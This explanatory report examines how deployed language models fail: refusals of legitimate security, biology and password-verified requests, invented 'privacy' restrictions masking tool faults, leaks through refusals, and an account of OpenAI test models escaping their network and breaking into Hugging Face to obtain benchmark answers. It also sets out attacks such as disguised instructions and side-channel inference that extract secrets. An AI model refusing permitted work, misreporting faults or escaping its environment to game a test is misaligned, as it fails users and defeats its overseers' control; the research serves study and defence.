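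For the support desk, the constraint replaces a loss of availability with a loss of integrity. If the model has no way to decline, the stolen-account email might produce a tidy record stating that the account shows no signs of fraud, whereas without the constraint it might have produced an error and reached a clerk. Adding "cannot determine" to every fixed list takes almost no work, but the operator has to test whether its model uses the option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented a public reaction in 90% of trials when it had such an option.

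### Failures that caution did not cause

Most of the published evidence on unusable output concerns ordinary formatting. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step task on general-knowledge and financial questions, with the schema in the prompt and no constrained decoding. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. In 681 of the failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in the marks that chat programs use to display code, and in another 263 the main fault was text that exceeded a length limit. Verma had no category for refusals, but a refusal in plain prose would have counted as a parse error, and only one parse error occurred. A single model, Haiku 4.5, produced 878 of the failures, so the overall failure rate of 28% is a poor estimate for the other eight.

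The same study shows how one fault can hide another. Removing the wrapping made only 48% of the wrapped outputs valid, because most of the rest were also too long. The error message sent back to the model covered only the parsing failure, so the feedback did not include the length problem until a later attempt. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got a substantial share of mathematics problems right, but with a simple prompt none of their answers was both correct and valid JSON.

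*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusals together with other faults. Katzy and colleagues asked eight models to judge computer-written code comments in five languages, using four prompt styles, and to return their verdicts as JSON. Most combinations rarely failed, but one small model, gpt-oss-20b, returned output the parser could not read for more than 20% of prompts. They attribute such failures to malformed JSON, endless repetition and "overeager refusals", but don't say how many came from each. The figure is therefore an upper limit on that model's refusals, and the true share is probably small because the material was code comments.

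The study also measured how often models returned valid JSON with empty fields. This was rare overall, but when one large Qwen model was asked to reason step by step, more than 60% of its responses in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch were empty. In most settings the model's output almost always parsed, so an operator that tested it in English and checked only for parsing errors could have deployed it for Dutch customers without noticing the problem. Nothing in the study suggests that caution caused the empty responses.

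Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarized industrial shift logs for the next crew. All of its output was valid JSON, but none of it met the schema, because required sections were missing or empty. A worker starting a shift would have seen no pending tasks and could not have told whether there were none or the model had omitted them.

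The engineers traced the fault to the design, which had the model write the whole document, including times and severity ratings that it only needed to copy. When ordinary code did the copying and the model made only the judgements, 47% of summaries met the schema. The summaries that still failed all came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The team made the software record what it had checked and that it had found nothing, and compliance rose to 73% and then 100%. The test used only 15 synthetic logs, so these percentages represent 7, 11 and 15 summaries, and real logs may be messier. Even so, explicitly recording an absence is a good remedy for blank fields, whatever their cause.

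*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest figure that could be mistaken for caution. It gave models 2,440 management dilemmas and told them to choose option A or B. In most of the dilemmas one option harmed people, and in the rest it damaged only things like furniture. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave no definite choice in 44.51% of cases when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning, but in only 0.20% without the limit. A search of the limited version's answers for phrases such as "cannot choose" found none, though it would have missed other wordings. Simhi and colleagues attribute the missing choices to the reasoning limit, and the comparison supports that explanation.

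The missing choices also distorted the safety results, since the benchmark counted each one as wrong. The limited model avoided harm to people in 34% of cases, against 56% for the unlimited one, and it accepted justified damage to objects in 48%, against 85%. If the missing answers were spread evenly, the limited model's rates on the dilemmas it answered would be about 62% and 87%, close to the unlimited model's. The short reasoning budget mostly made the model fail to answer, but the scores alone make the model look both more harmful and more timid.

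A model may word an answer as a refusal without acting out of caution. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four models simulated business tools that returned a success code with empty or damaged data. In 57% of 396 usable runs, the model presented the fault as a real result, such as by reporting that no transactions existed. In one run, it blamed a restriction that did not exist. After Singh added a standard instruction to protect privacy, the models invented restrictions in 15 of 380 runs (about 4%), and most of these restrictions concerned medical records. A program that counted phrases like "for privacy reasons" would have recorded these answers as refusals, and staff might have loosened a filter when they needed to repair a database.

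A failure clearly comes from safety behaviour if it carries a provider's refusal label or a filter's error, or if it is a prose refusal that a person has read and checked against what the system could do. A refused message that stays in the history also counts, although the operator's own code prolongs the damage. Wrapped JSON, overlong fields and dropped sections are ordinary engineering faults. Blank fields and truncated output can have either cause, so an operator should not count them as refusals without further evidence.

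### Failures across many steps

A failure rate that looks tolerable for one request becomes serious when a task needs many. Suppose the support desk replaces its single request with an agent that takes 20 steps per email, such as looking up the account, checking recent payments and drafting the reply, and that each step needs the result of the one before. If each step fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the share of tasks that finish is

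0.99^20 ≈ 0.818,

or about 82%. Of 100,000 emails a day, roughly 18,000 would not get through. At a failure rate of 5% per step, only 36% of tasks would finish. To complete 99% of tasks, the desk would need each step to fail no more than about once in 2,000 times.

Real failures are seldom independent. An email about a stolen account contains the same suspicious words at every step, so a classifier that would stop it at step 3 might well have stopped it at step 1. Because such failures overlap, the share of tasks that finish is between 82% and 99%. That is better for the desk as a whole, but the failures fall repeatedly on the same kinds of customer, who would include victims of account theft. The calculation also assumes that a failed step stops the task. A blank field may not stop it, in which case the agent finishes with missing or invented information in its result, and the completion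 rate is misleadingly high.

Retries can greatly raise the completion rate if the failures are ones a retry can fix. In Verma's study, none of Haiku 4.5's first attempts at a step passed validation, but with up to three retries per step the model completed 142 of 166 three-step runs. If the desk's 1% failure rate per step came entirely from random formatting errors, one retry would cut it to 0.01%, and 99.8% of the 20-step tasks would finish. Retries help less with refusals. Anthropic notes that the same model will usually refuse the same request again, and recommends using a different model for the second try. If the 1% were all refusals, retrying with the same model would leave the completion rate close to 82%.

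## Overcautious refusals of legitimate requests

Retrying seldom fixes a refusal, because whatever triggered it is usually still in the request. In the stolen-account email, the trigger was probably the vocabulary. Measured rates of false refusal range from about one in ten thousand to more than nine in ten, depending on the model, the subject and whether the measurement includes the filters around the model.

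### Why false refusals happen

Developers train models to refuse using examples, and train safety classifiers on text labelled harmful or harmless. Both react to new text partly by how closely it resembles the harmful examples. A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program, but the question shares a verb with questions about murder. The first benchmark for this problem, XSTest, had 250 safe prompts that looked unsafe, and a successor, OR-Bench, had 80,000. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) recounts OR-Bench's finding that, among 32 models, the more safety-aligned ones tended to refuse harmless prompts more often.

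Current models rarely refuse harmless prompts just because they contain a word like "kill", but they still refuse many that resemble dangerous requests more closely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on XSTest in August 2026, and none refused more than 2.8% of the prompts. The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that are harder to distinguish from dangerous ones.

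A model that understood requests better would still refuse some legitimate ones, because defenders and attackers can send the same words. An engineer who wants to test a repair may ask for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Saying that she owns the system would not distinguish her from an attacker, who could make the same claim.

Developers have also had more reason to worry about models complying with harmful requests than about models refusing legitimate ones. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, points out that most safety benchmarks count any refusal as a success. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, and a developer who relied on that score would never see the legitimate requests it refused. This explanation fits 2024 models better than 2026 models, because at least one large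 provider, Anthropic, now publishes refusals of harmless prompts alongside its results on harmful ones.

### Refusals during a cyber-defence competition

The March 2026 study *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 prompts written during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because only defenders wrote the prompts, the researchers treated every request as legitimate.

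The study tested three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June version), OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All three were well over a year old when the study came out, and several generations of models have followed. The results are therefore more useful for understanding what triggers a refusal than for predicting how often a current model will refuse.

The models refused 12.2% of all prompts, for a total of 291 refusals. Claude refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of 11 terms attackers use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", which is 2.72 times the 11.2% refusal rate for the other prompts.

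The rates also varied widely by task:

| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points in a computer's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis fits the idea that vocabulary matters, since people rarely need an attacker's words to ask about a log. The figure for system hardening fits it less well, because "harden" and "lock down" are defenders' words. The researchers' analysis suggests that the models were responding to something broader than single terms. They built several predictors of refusal and measured how often each ranked a refused prompt above an answered one, with guessing expected to score 0.5. A predictor based only on whether a prompt contained the listed terms or a claim of authority scored 0.572, while one based on a numerical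 summary of the prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were on the defending team or taking part in a competition, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. The researchers suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them. Distrust would be a sensible response to a claim that nobody can check, even though it penalises people who are telling the truth. Students may also have been more likely to make these claims when they wanted something aggressive, although the researchers attribute part of the difference to the claims themselves, based on a follow-up experiment.

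The study's most striking figure, a 50.0% refusal rate for prompts that contained both a listed term and a claim of authority, is also its weakest. The published percentages imply that about 118 prompts contained a listed term and only about ten of those also claimed authority, so the figure comes from roughly five refusals.

The researchers' method of detecting refusals probably inflated the other rates too. Their program searched each response for phrases such as "could be used for" and "potentially malicious". A helpful explanation of malware could easily contain either phrase, but one of a log file probably wouldn't, so the program may have exaggerated the differences between tasks as well as the total. On a sample of 200 responses, it counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%, so the researchers describe their rates as upper bounds. Jordan found that phrase matching can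 err in both directions. It put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two other models acting as judges put it at 20.9%. The phrase-matching rate was higher because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave a rate of 7.0%, while the judges gave 11.5%.

Despite these problems, the finding about authority should concern anyone who builds security agents. Operators commonly state in an agent's standing instructions that it has permission to analyse threats. *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that such a statement might increase refusals rather than reduce them, and if an agent refuses halfway through an incident, there may be no person at hand to step in. The study didn't test agents, so operators have reason to compare their own agents' refusals with and without the statement.

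### Withholding information after the correct password

The students' claims of authority were unverifiable, but a model can also fail a user whose authority it can check. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces PasswordEval, a test with 500 scenarios. In each, the model's instructions contain a password and a piece of confidential information, which the model may reveal only to a user who supplies the password. The user's request comes in two versions, one with the correct password and one without it.

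| Model | Correct password: information given | No correct password: nothing leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| o3 | 90.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 58.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 36.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 95.0% | 63.4% |

GPT-4o kept every secret from users without the password, but it also failed about one in six users who had followed the rule. Qwen-3 4B, a small model, made the opposite mistake and often gave away the password itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly perfectly with both groups of users, so a model doesn't have to turn away legitimate users to protect a secret.

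Some failures in the middle column were not refusals. Sam and colleagues checked for an exact match with the confidential text, so a reply failed if it paraphrased the text or gave it but also repeated the password. The true refusal rate is therefore lower than the table suggests. However, the researchers added a worked example to each prompt, which they found made the GPT models less likely to refuse. An operator who left it out might see worse results.

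The same researchers also embedded the requests in a jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its rules. GPT-4o then gave the information to only 37.8% of users with the correct password, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it to 96.0%. Sam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to refuse anything inside a recognisable jailbreak. The practical loss is small because few real customers would write a jailbreak when they already know the password. But the result shows that a model can refuse a user with a valid password because the request resembles an attack. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

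### Refusals in biology

Biologists have a similar problem to security staff, because research on a harmless protein and research on a toxin can use the same methods. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts to measure how well models tell the two apart. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task and differ only in the target. The first target is an ordinary human protein, the second comes from a serious pathogen, and the third comes from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026 they ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models, and the models refused 20.0% of the attempts with a human protein. Refusal rates were uneven, as a selection of the results shows.

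| Model | Refused, human protein | Refused, most dangerous target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The right-hand column is harder to judge than the left because its prompts describe plausible research that a qualified laboratory might have good reason to ask about. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts that openly asked for something harmful. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and the Claude models each refused these in all 75 attempts, while Mistral Large 3 refused once. Grok refused 3.0% of the harmless prompts and 100% of the openly harmful ones, which is good evidence that a model can refuse plainly harmful biology without refusing much harmless work.

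Upgrading a model without testing it can increase refusals of harmless requests, as a comparison of two versions of Claude shows. If a prompt counts as refused when most of its five attempts were refused, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of the 23, 21 were about human proteins. Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on it there. A laboratory that switched to Opus 4.7 would have had more than twice as many harmless requests refused.

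Many of these refusals probably originate outside the model. On the 15 harmful prompts, all of Anthropic's refusals were content-filter blocks. In the main test, 99.8% of its refusals had the same stated reason, safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter with a few standard responses. The type of task also seems to strongly affect whether a request is refused, even when the target is harmless. For human proteins, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

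Weidener and colleagues also cite an older test on controlled substances that found a similar split between companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a model from Mistral attempted all of them. A chemist or pharmacist choosing between two models may not know that the choice affects which questions they can get answered.

### Providers' published rates

Providers' own figures are far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document of test results released with the model in July, reports that the model refused 0.09% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. In Anthropic's chat app, which gives the model extra instructions, the rate was 0.47%. Those instructions also raised the share of harmful prompts that got a harmless response from 96.34% to 98.54%. They prevented about three-fifths of the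 harmful responses but added roughly four false refusals per thousand harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

These figures exclude the classifiers that run alongside the model in production. Jordan sent 5,914 prompts labelled harmless to Opus 5 through Anthropic's public service, where a classifier blocked 517 (nearly 9%) and the model itself refused about another 5%. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused a further 6.2%. Jordan tested six models, and a classifier blocked a substantial share of prompts only for Opus 5.

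Many of Jordan's prompts were chosen for benchmarks because they tend to provoke refusals, so an ordinary business would see far fewer refusals. Even so, an operator who used the 0.09% figure to plan for Opus 5 would ignore the part of the system that stopped more harmless prompts than the model did.

The gap may have been wider for Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest rate in Anthropic's published comparison, at 0.01%. In a small test published on the website seconds0 in June 2026, the model's classifier blocked 43 of 120 exam questions (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test has no named author and only 15 questions per subject, so the 36% figure deserves little weight, but Anthropic's later statements are broadly consistent with it. Anthropic reported that the successor model, Fable 5.1,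 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also said that the cyber classifiers would "continue to block some benign or borderline uses" while it worked on their accuracy, and that they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Sometimes a provider reduces harmful compliance but increases overcautious refusals. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

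### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a real attack on its systems. The company hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish and download. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software and ran code on one of its machines. The intruder, a system of AI agents that carried out many thousands of separate actions, then collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort security alerts.

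The company then had to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. It planned to use language models to build a timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Staff first sent the log to leading commercial models, but it was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

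Hugging Face restored availability by moving the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Running the model itself also improved confidentiality, because the attacker's data and the credentials in the log stayed on the company's systems.

At that point nobody outside the attack knew whose models were behind it. On 21 July, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that they were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. To find the upper limit of their ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers it uses in production. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's network,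 used it to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. OpenAI called these findings preliminary and later brought in outside reviewers to assess the models' behavior.

The attacker therefore faced weaker safeguards than the people investigating it. Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group Talos, calls the burden that restrictive models place on security teams "the safety penalty". But the incident also shows why providers want the restrictions, since models with reduced refusals had broken into a company that had nothing to do with the test. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and recommended that defenders have a suitable model of their own ready before an incident.

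It is unclear how much harm the blocked requests did, because Hugging Face did not name the providers or say how much time it lost before switching. The analysis still finished in hours, so the delay was probably modest for a company with the staff and hardware to run a large model. A firm without those resources might have had to read the log by hand.

### Verified access and its critics

AI providers accept that their safeguards block some cybersecurity defenders. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report on refusals in security work, their main explanation is that the same request can help either an attacker or a defender, so they try to find out who is asking.

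OpenAI does this through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. InternetUA lists searching for vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking repairs among the work it permits, with further levels of clearance for riskier tasks such as writing exploits. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the intrusion. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants, sets these terms:

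| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | None |

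Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

Verification addresses one cause of false refusals better than any sentence in a prompt could. Anthropic attaches the permission to an account or workspace, so an attacker cannot obtain it just by typing a claim. Campbell had asked for authority to be a signal in the system rather than just text for the model to interpret. Verification does not cure models' tendency to refuse requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, and applicants have complained about the process.

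*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a November post on the techtipsy blog, is an engineer's account of asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in a product he works on. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. According to Anthropic's guide, developers don't need verification to patch known issues. If his account is complete, he shouldn't have needed verification, and the refusal was false by Anthropic's own standard.

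Other refusals in the same field are deliberate. Opus 5's safeguards allow anyone to search source code for flaws, but they block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which users usually receive software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It acknowledges that some people examine compiled programs for innocent reasons. A researcher who has the owner's permission is making a legitimate request that the general policy blocks, and she is meant to get access through verification.

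The complaint about delay is justified for emergencies. Two days is a reasonable wait for a planned project, but the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several clusters in a weekend. A company that first applies during an attack will probably finish its investigation some other way. Anthropic grants applicants a lower tier, if they qualify for it, while it reviews their application for a higher one, so applying early for basic access takes an organisation little time.

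The identity checks require individual applicants to show a government-issued photo ID and may also require a live selfie, and techtipsy doubted that the data would stay safe. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* described similar fears among users when Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a contractor called Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary but does not copy them. The contract lets Persona use the data only to verify identities and improve its fraud prevention. These terms address the fear that Anthropic will use the images for other purposes, but they can't rule out a theft from Persona, which was closer to techtipsy's concern.

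He also objected that applicants lose any exemption from data retention, which matters to a company that does not want its code stored elsewhere. That is now only partly true, because an organisation that already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Otherwise, Anthropic requires retention by default so that it can monitor for misuse.

The last common complaint is that verified users still get inconsistent results. InternetUA reports that the same request may get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on another. Anthropic acknowledges part of this, warning approved users that permitted work may still be refused or blocked by classifiers. These are practitioners' reports, not measurements, but Jordan measured something similar outside the verification programmes. After a model refused a prompt from the harmless or controversial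 sets, Jordan sent the identical prompt four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the prompts drew a mixture of refusals and answers, or between 21.8% and 34.5% under a looser count. Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually stable, though exceptions are fairly common. A security team could reasonably find this inconsistency worse than a firm rule, because it cannot plan around a tool that may not work on a given day.

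Inconsistency disrupts this work because checking a flaw often means attacking it. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told InternetUA that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A suspected flaw may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. If the model refuses at this step, the team cannot tell which suspected flaws need urgent repair.

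Some teams have responded by moving to open-weight models, and the head of RemoteThreat argues that the providers' policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese ones. Confidentiality is another reason to move. The security company Crowdfense does its most sensitive work on local systems so that details of unknown flaws, which can be worth millions of dollars, never leave its control, and it would presumably do so even if commercial models never refused requests.

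techtipsy's broader objection is that criminals don't apply for approval and simply use models without safeguards. This is a fair point about attacks that an open model can already carry out. It carries less weight where the restricted models are more capable, since there the safeguards may deny a criminal something he can't get elsewhere.

Verification offers the imaginary support desk little help. Anthropic's programme covers an organisation's own security work by default, but serving customers requires separate approval. Anthropic grants that approval for security services and for defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model. It does not yet accept applications for other customer-facing products, such as those in which customers can write prompts. The operator could prove its own identity to Anthropic with a business registration number and a passport, but this would not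 verify the customer who emails about a stolen account and mentions hacking.

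## Why refusing does not always prevent a leak

Refusing often prevents leaks, since an unsent reply cannot expose a stranger's home address. Operators tolerate false refusals partly for this reason, and a support desk that blocks 999 legitimate emails a day may assume that it is at least protecting confidential data. But a model can quote a secret while declining to share it, or reveal the secret by avoiding it too carefully. A user whom the model turns away may also take the same data somewhere less safe.

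### Four outcomes of a task

A model can leak information whether or not it completes a task, so a task can end in four ways. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) measured all four outcomes in AI agents that work across a person's calendar, messages, to-do list and other apps. They gave 15 models the contents of the apps and the same 117 everyday requests, such as sending a manager a status update, with no attacks on the models. For each request, they listed the items the output had to include and the items its recipient should not see. A task counted as complete only if the output contained every required item, and as a leak if it contained any prohibited one.

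The table gives the results for two of the models, with an example of each outcome. In the example, a customer asks the support desk when her new card will arrive. She copies in a colleague, who should not learn that she missed a loan payment.

| Outcome | Example | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, no leak | The reply gives the delivery date | 3.4% | 30.7% |
| Completed, leak | The reply gives the date and mentions the missed payment | 40.2% | 13.7% |
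| Not completed, no leak | The model declines or leaves the draft blank | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Not completed, leak | The reply omits the date but mentions the missed payment | 22.2% | 5.1% |

Kimi K2.6 failed to complete 66 of the 117 tasks and leaked in 26 of those failures. It completed only four tasks without leaking.

Most of the incomplete leaks were probably not refusals. Goel and Gurevych counted an output as a refusal only if it was empty or evasive, and such an output is unlikely to reveal a secret. More likely, the model attempted the task, left out something the recipient needed and included something they shouldn't have seen. In one run on a live version of the apps, an agent disclosed medical information during a calendar action that then failed.

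A single "safe" score can hide these cases. If a benchmark treated every uncompleted task as safe, it would rate Kimi K2.6 safe in 60% of scenarios, although the model leaked in 62% of them. An accurate leak rate reported without a completion rate can also mislead. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.7%, so they look similar. But GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of the requests, while Opus 4.7 refused 1.7%. Among the tasks they attempted, GPT-5.4 leaked in 32.4% and Opus 4.7 in 14.0%.

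These rates are better for comparing models than for predicting leaks in practice. An automated search generated the scenarios and kept the ones in which other models tended to leak, so ordinary requests should cause leaks less often.

Automated judges may add to the problem if they treat refusal wording as evidence of safety. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) calls this the "refusal-cue shortcut" and tests nine safety classifiers for it by inserting refusal phrases into harmful responses and checking whether the verdict changes to harmless. The test concerns harmful content, but operators who use a classifier to detect leaks have the same reason to check it on refusals.

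### Refusals that quote the secret

Some refusals contain the secret. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested models on certificates of origin, which exporters use to document where their goods come from. The certificates named the exporter, the producer and the buyer, and the model's instructions required it to protect those identities. The study ran 20 adversarial tasks five times each on nine model set-ups, and the model could see a protected value in every trial. Of 895 usable trials, 52 leaked the value in the final answer. The model had complied with the request in 25 of those 52 trials, and in the other 27 it refused but quoted the value while refusing.

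A refusal can reveal the information it is meant to protect, as in "I can't disclose that the buyer is Harbour Foods." A program that searches for refusal phrases would count this as keeping the name confidential, even though the person who asked now has it. If the request was legitimate and the refusal was mistaken, the operator has suffered both breakage and leakage.

The 27 cases are about 3% of the trials, but the share of refusals that leak can't be calculated without the total number of refusals. The leaks were concentrated in a few of the nine set-ups, and three set-ups had none. The failure is therefore real but probably uncommon in a well-chosen model. When the program recognises a refusal, it can easily prevent a leak by replacing the model's wording with a fixed message. Refusals in ordinary prose carry no label, so the operator also needs to search every outgoing reply for the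 protected values, including replies that look like refusals.

### Secrets that show through ordinary answers

A model can leak a secret without stating it, and searching its replies for the secret will not find such a leak. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to keep it private. The researchers asked for the number directly in 160 queries, and no model revealed it. They then made harmless requests, such as one for 20 random two-digit numbers, and trained a second, smaller model to guess the secret from the replies. The best version of this attack recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of the four-digit secrets from Opus.

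According to the researchers, a model avoids saying the number it has to protect, which leaves a gap in its outputs. Suppose a model picks codes from 00 to 99 at random but never picks the secret one. After 200 picks, about 13 of the permitted codes would also be missing by chance, so an observer could not tell which missing code was the secret. After 1,000 picks, the secret would almost certainly be the only code missing. Real models don't pick evenly, so the attacker first has to learn which numbers each model tends to pick.

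Other results support this explanation but don't quite prove it. When the context contained several numbers and the instructions protected only one, the attack recovered the protected number and did no better than chance on the rest. Models that avoided the secret more also tended to leak more, but this trend came mainly from the difference between models that leaked a lot and models that barely leaked. GPT-5.4 avoided its secret slightly more than Opus 4.6 but leaked less.

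If avoidance causes the leak, a sterner instruction could make it worse. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with five wordings of the instruction and measured the share of digits the attack guessed correctly. Random guessing would score 0.1, because a digit has ten possible values. The table shows results for four of the wordings on four models.

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard wording | One short line | PIN in a confidential memory file |
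|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The long policy forbade the model to output, paraphrase or encode the secret, or to confirm guesses about it. The short line was little more than "Keep it private." For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the attack was far more successful under the long policy. The wording made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing under any wording.

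The low scores in the table are weaker evidence than the high ones. The researchers trained the guessing model only on replies under the standard wording, so it may have missed a different pattern that the short line produced. The wordings also differed in length and layout, not just force, and each score rests on only ten secrets. But a poor match between training and test would not explain why the attack scored higher on the long policy than on the standard wording.

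The risk to a support desk is lower than the figures suggest, because the attacker must know which model the desk uses and how long the secret is, and the most revealing requests asked for lists of numbers. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets, but one-digit secrets were easier to recover. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot, deleted every digit from its replies, and could still identify its secret digit in 61% of 80 trials, compared with 10% by chance. All of these models have successors, which may behave differently.

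An attacker who can give the model instructions can extract a secret more directly by disguising the request. Fairoze and colleagues placed a nine-digit US Social Security number in the files of a simulated personal assistant. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed it in about 350 direct requests to each. When the researchers used a disguised instruction to request as many exclamation marks as the number's first digit, they recovered that digit in 68 of 70 trials on Opus and 62 of 70 on Gemini.

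### Refusals as a signal

A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose someone asks the support desk whether a neighbour's account is under investigation for fraud. If the model answers "no" for accounts that aren't under investigation and refuses for those that are, a refusal reveals the investigation. A rule against confirming guesses fails in the same way if the model denies wrong guesses and refuses to comment on right ones.

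*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports behavior in one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro, that could let an attacker use it as an oracle, a system whose responses help someone test guesses about a secret. An oracle is much more useful to an attacker if it can test guesses about part of a secret and not just the whole. A 16-character password made of digits and upper- and lower-case letters has about 5 × 10^28 possible values, but an attacker who could check each character separately would need at most 62 guesses per character, or 992 in total.

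Defenders can also use this idea. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from October 2026, describes what the company calls guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. When a guardrail stops a model from helping attackers, it can also point to a problem that defenders can act on. For example, if a model reviewed nine files without trouble and a guardrail stopped it at the tenth, an engineer might sensibly check the tenth file first. An attacker could presumably draw the same conclusion. The signal is bound to be noisy, though, because guardrails also stop a good deal of harmless work.

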